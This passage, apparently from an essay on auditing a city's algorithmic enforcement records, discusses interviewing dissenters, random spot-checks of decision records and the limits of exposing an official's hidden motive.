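The lawyer and the tenants' group who objected to the street code have a reason to remember what the record leaves out. The interviewer should speak to them separately, before they read the record. She should ask mostly about events, such as when they first heard that the model would use the street, because people report events more reliably than motives. If the lawyer recalls that the head of enforcement promised inspectors the street code in January, the interviewer can look for an email that confirms it. Dissenters may also hold grudges, so she should treat their accounts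 as leads rather than proof.

Having an outsider read the records mainly tests their adequacy, but it can also expose some false ones. The reader should get several records at once, because a phrase that looks reasonable in one may turn out to be in all of them. She can also apply the stated rule to the listed evidence, as with the clinical trial.

The city doesn't have the resources to run all five checks on every record, so it could pick records at random without warning the teams. Suppose it has 20 records and two are false in ways that the checks would reveal. If it checks five records, the chance of finding at least one of the two is 1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or about 45%. If it checks ten, the chance is about 76%. The IT department should also keep its own copy of each record from the day someone files it, to catch anyone who edits records before an audit and changes them back afterward.

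### What stays hidden

These checks would miss some false reasons. Suppose that E. Visser, the head of enforcement, wanted the street code because residents of one street had once embarrassed her department. The test then happened to favour the street code, and she gave the result as her reason. If she never told anyone about the grudge, the source code, the logs, the emails and the dissenters' memories would be the same as if she had been sincere. Zhao and colleagues accept the same limit for AI agents, where even a complete set of records can't establish what the person who approved an action understood or intended.

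The city has a better chance of checking Visser's recorded reason against a series of decisions than against a single one. If she claims to follow the tests but keeps choosing the street-based option even when it loses, the city can see that from her decisions. But if that option always wins, nobody can find out whether she would have chosen it anyway.

The owner can still dispute the stated reason on its merits, whatever Visser's motive was. The hidden motive does more damage if it determined which options the team tested. Visser might have kept quiet about a fourth option, such as using the street but capping the number of visits to any one street. Rerunning the three recorded tests would not reveal the omission. An outside reader might think of the cap herself but couldn't tell whether Visser had suppressed the idea or never thought of it.
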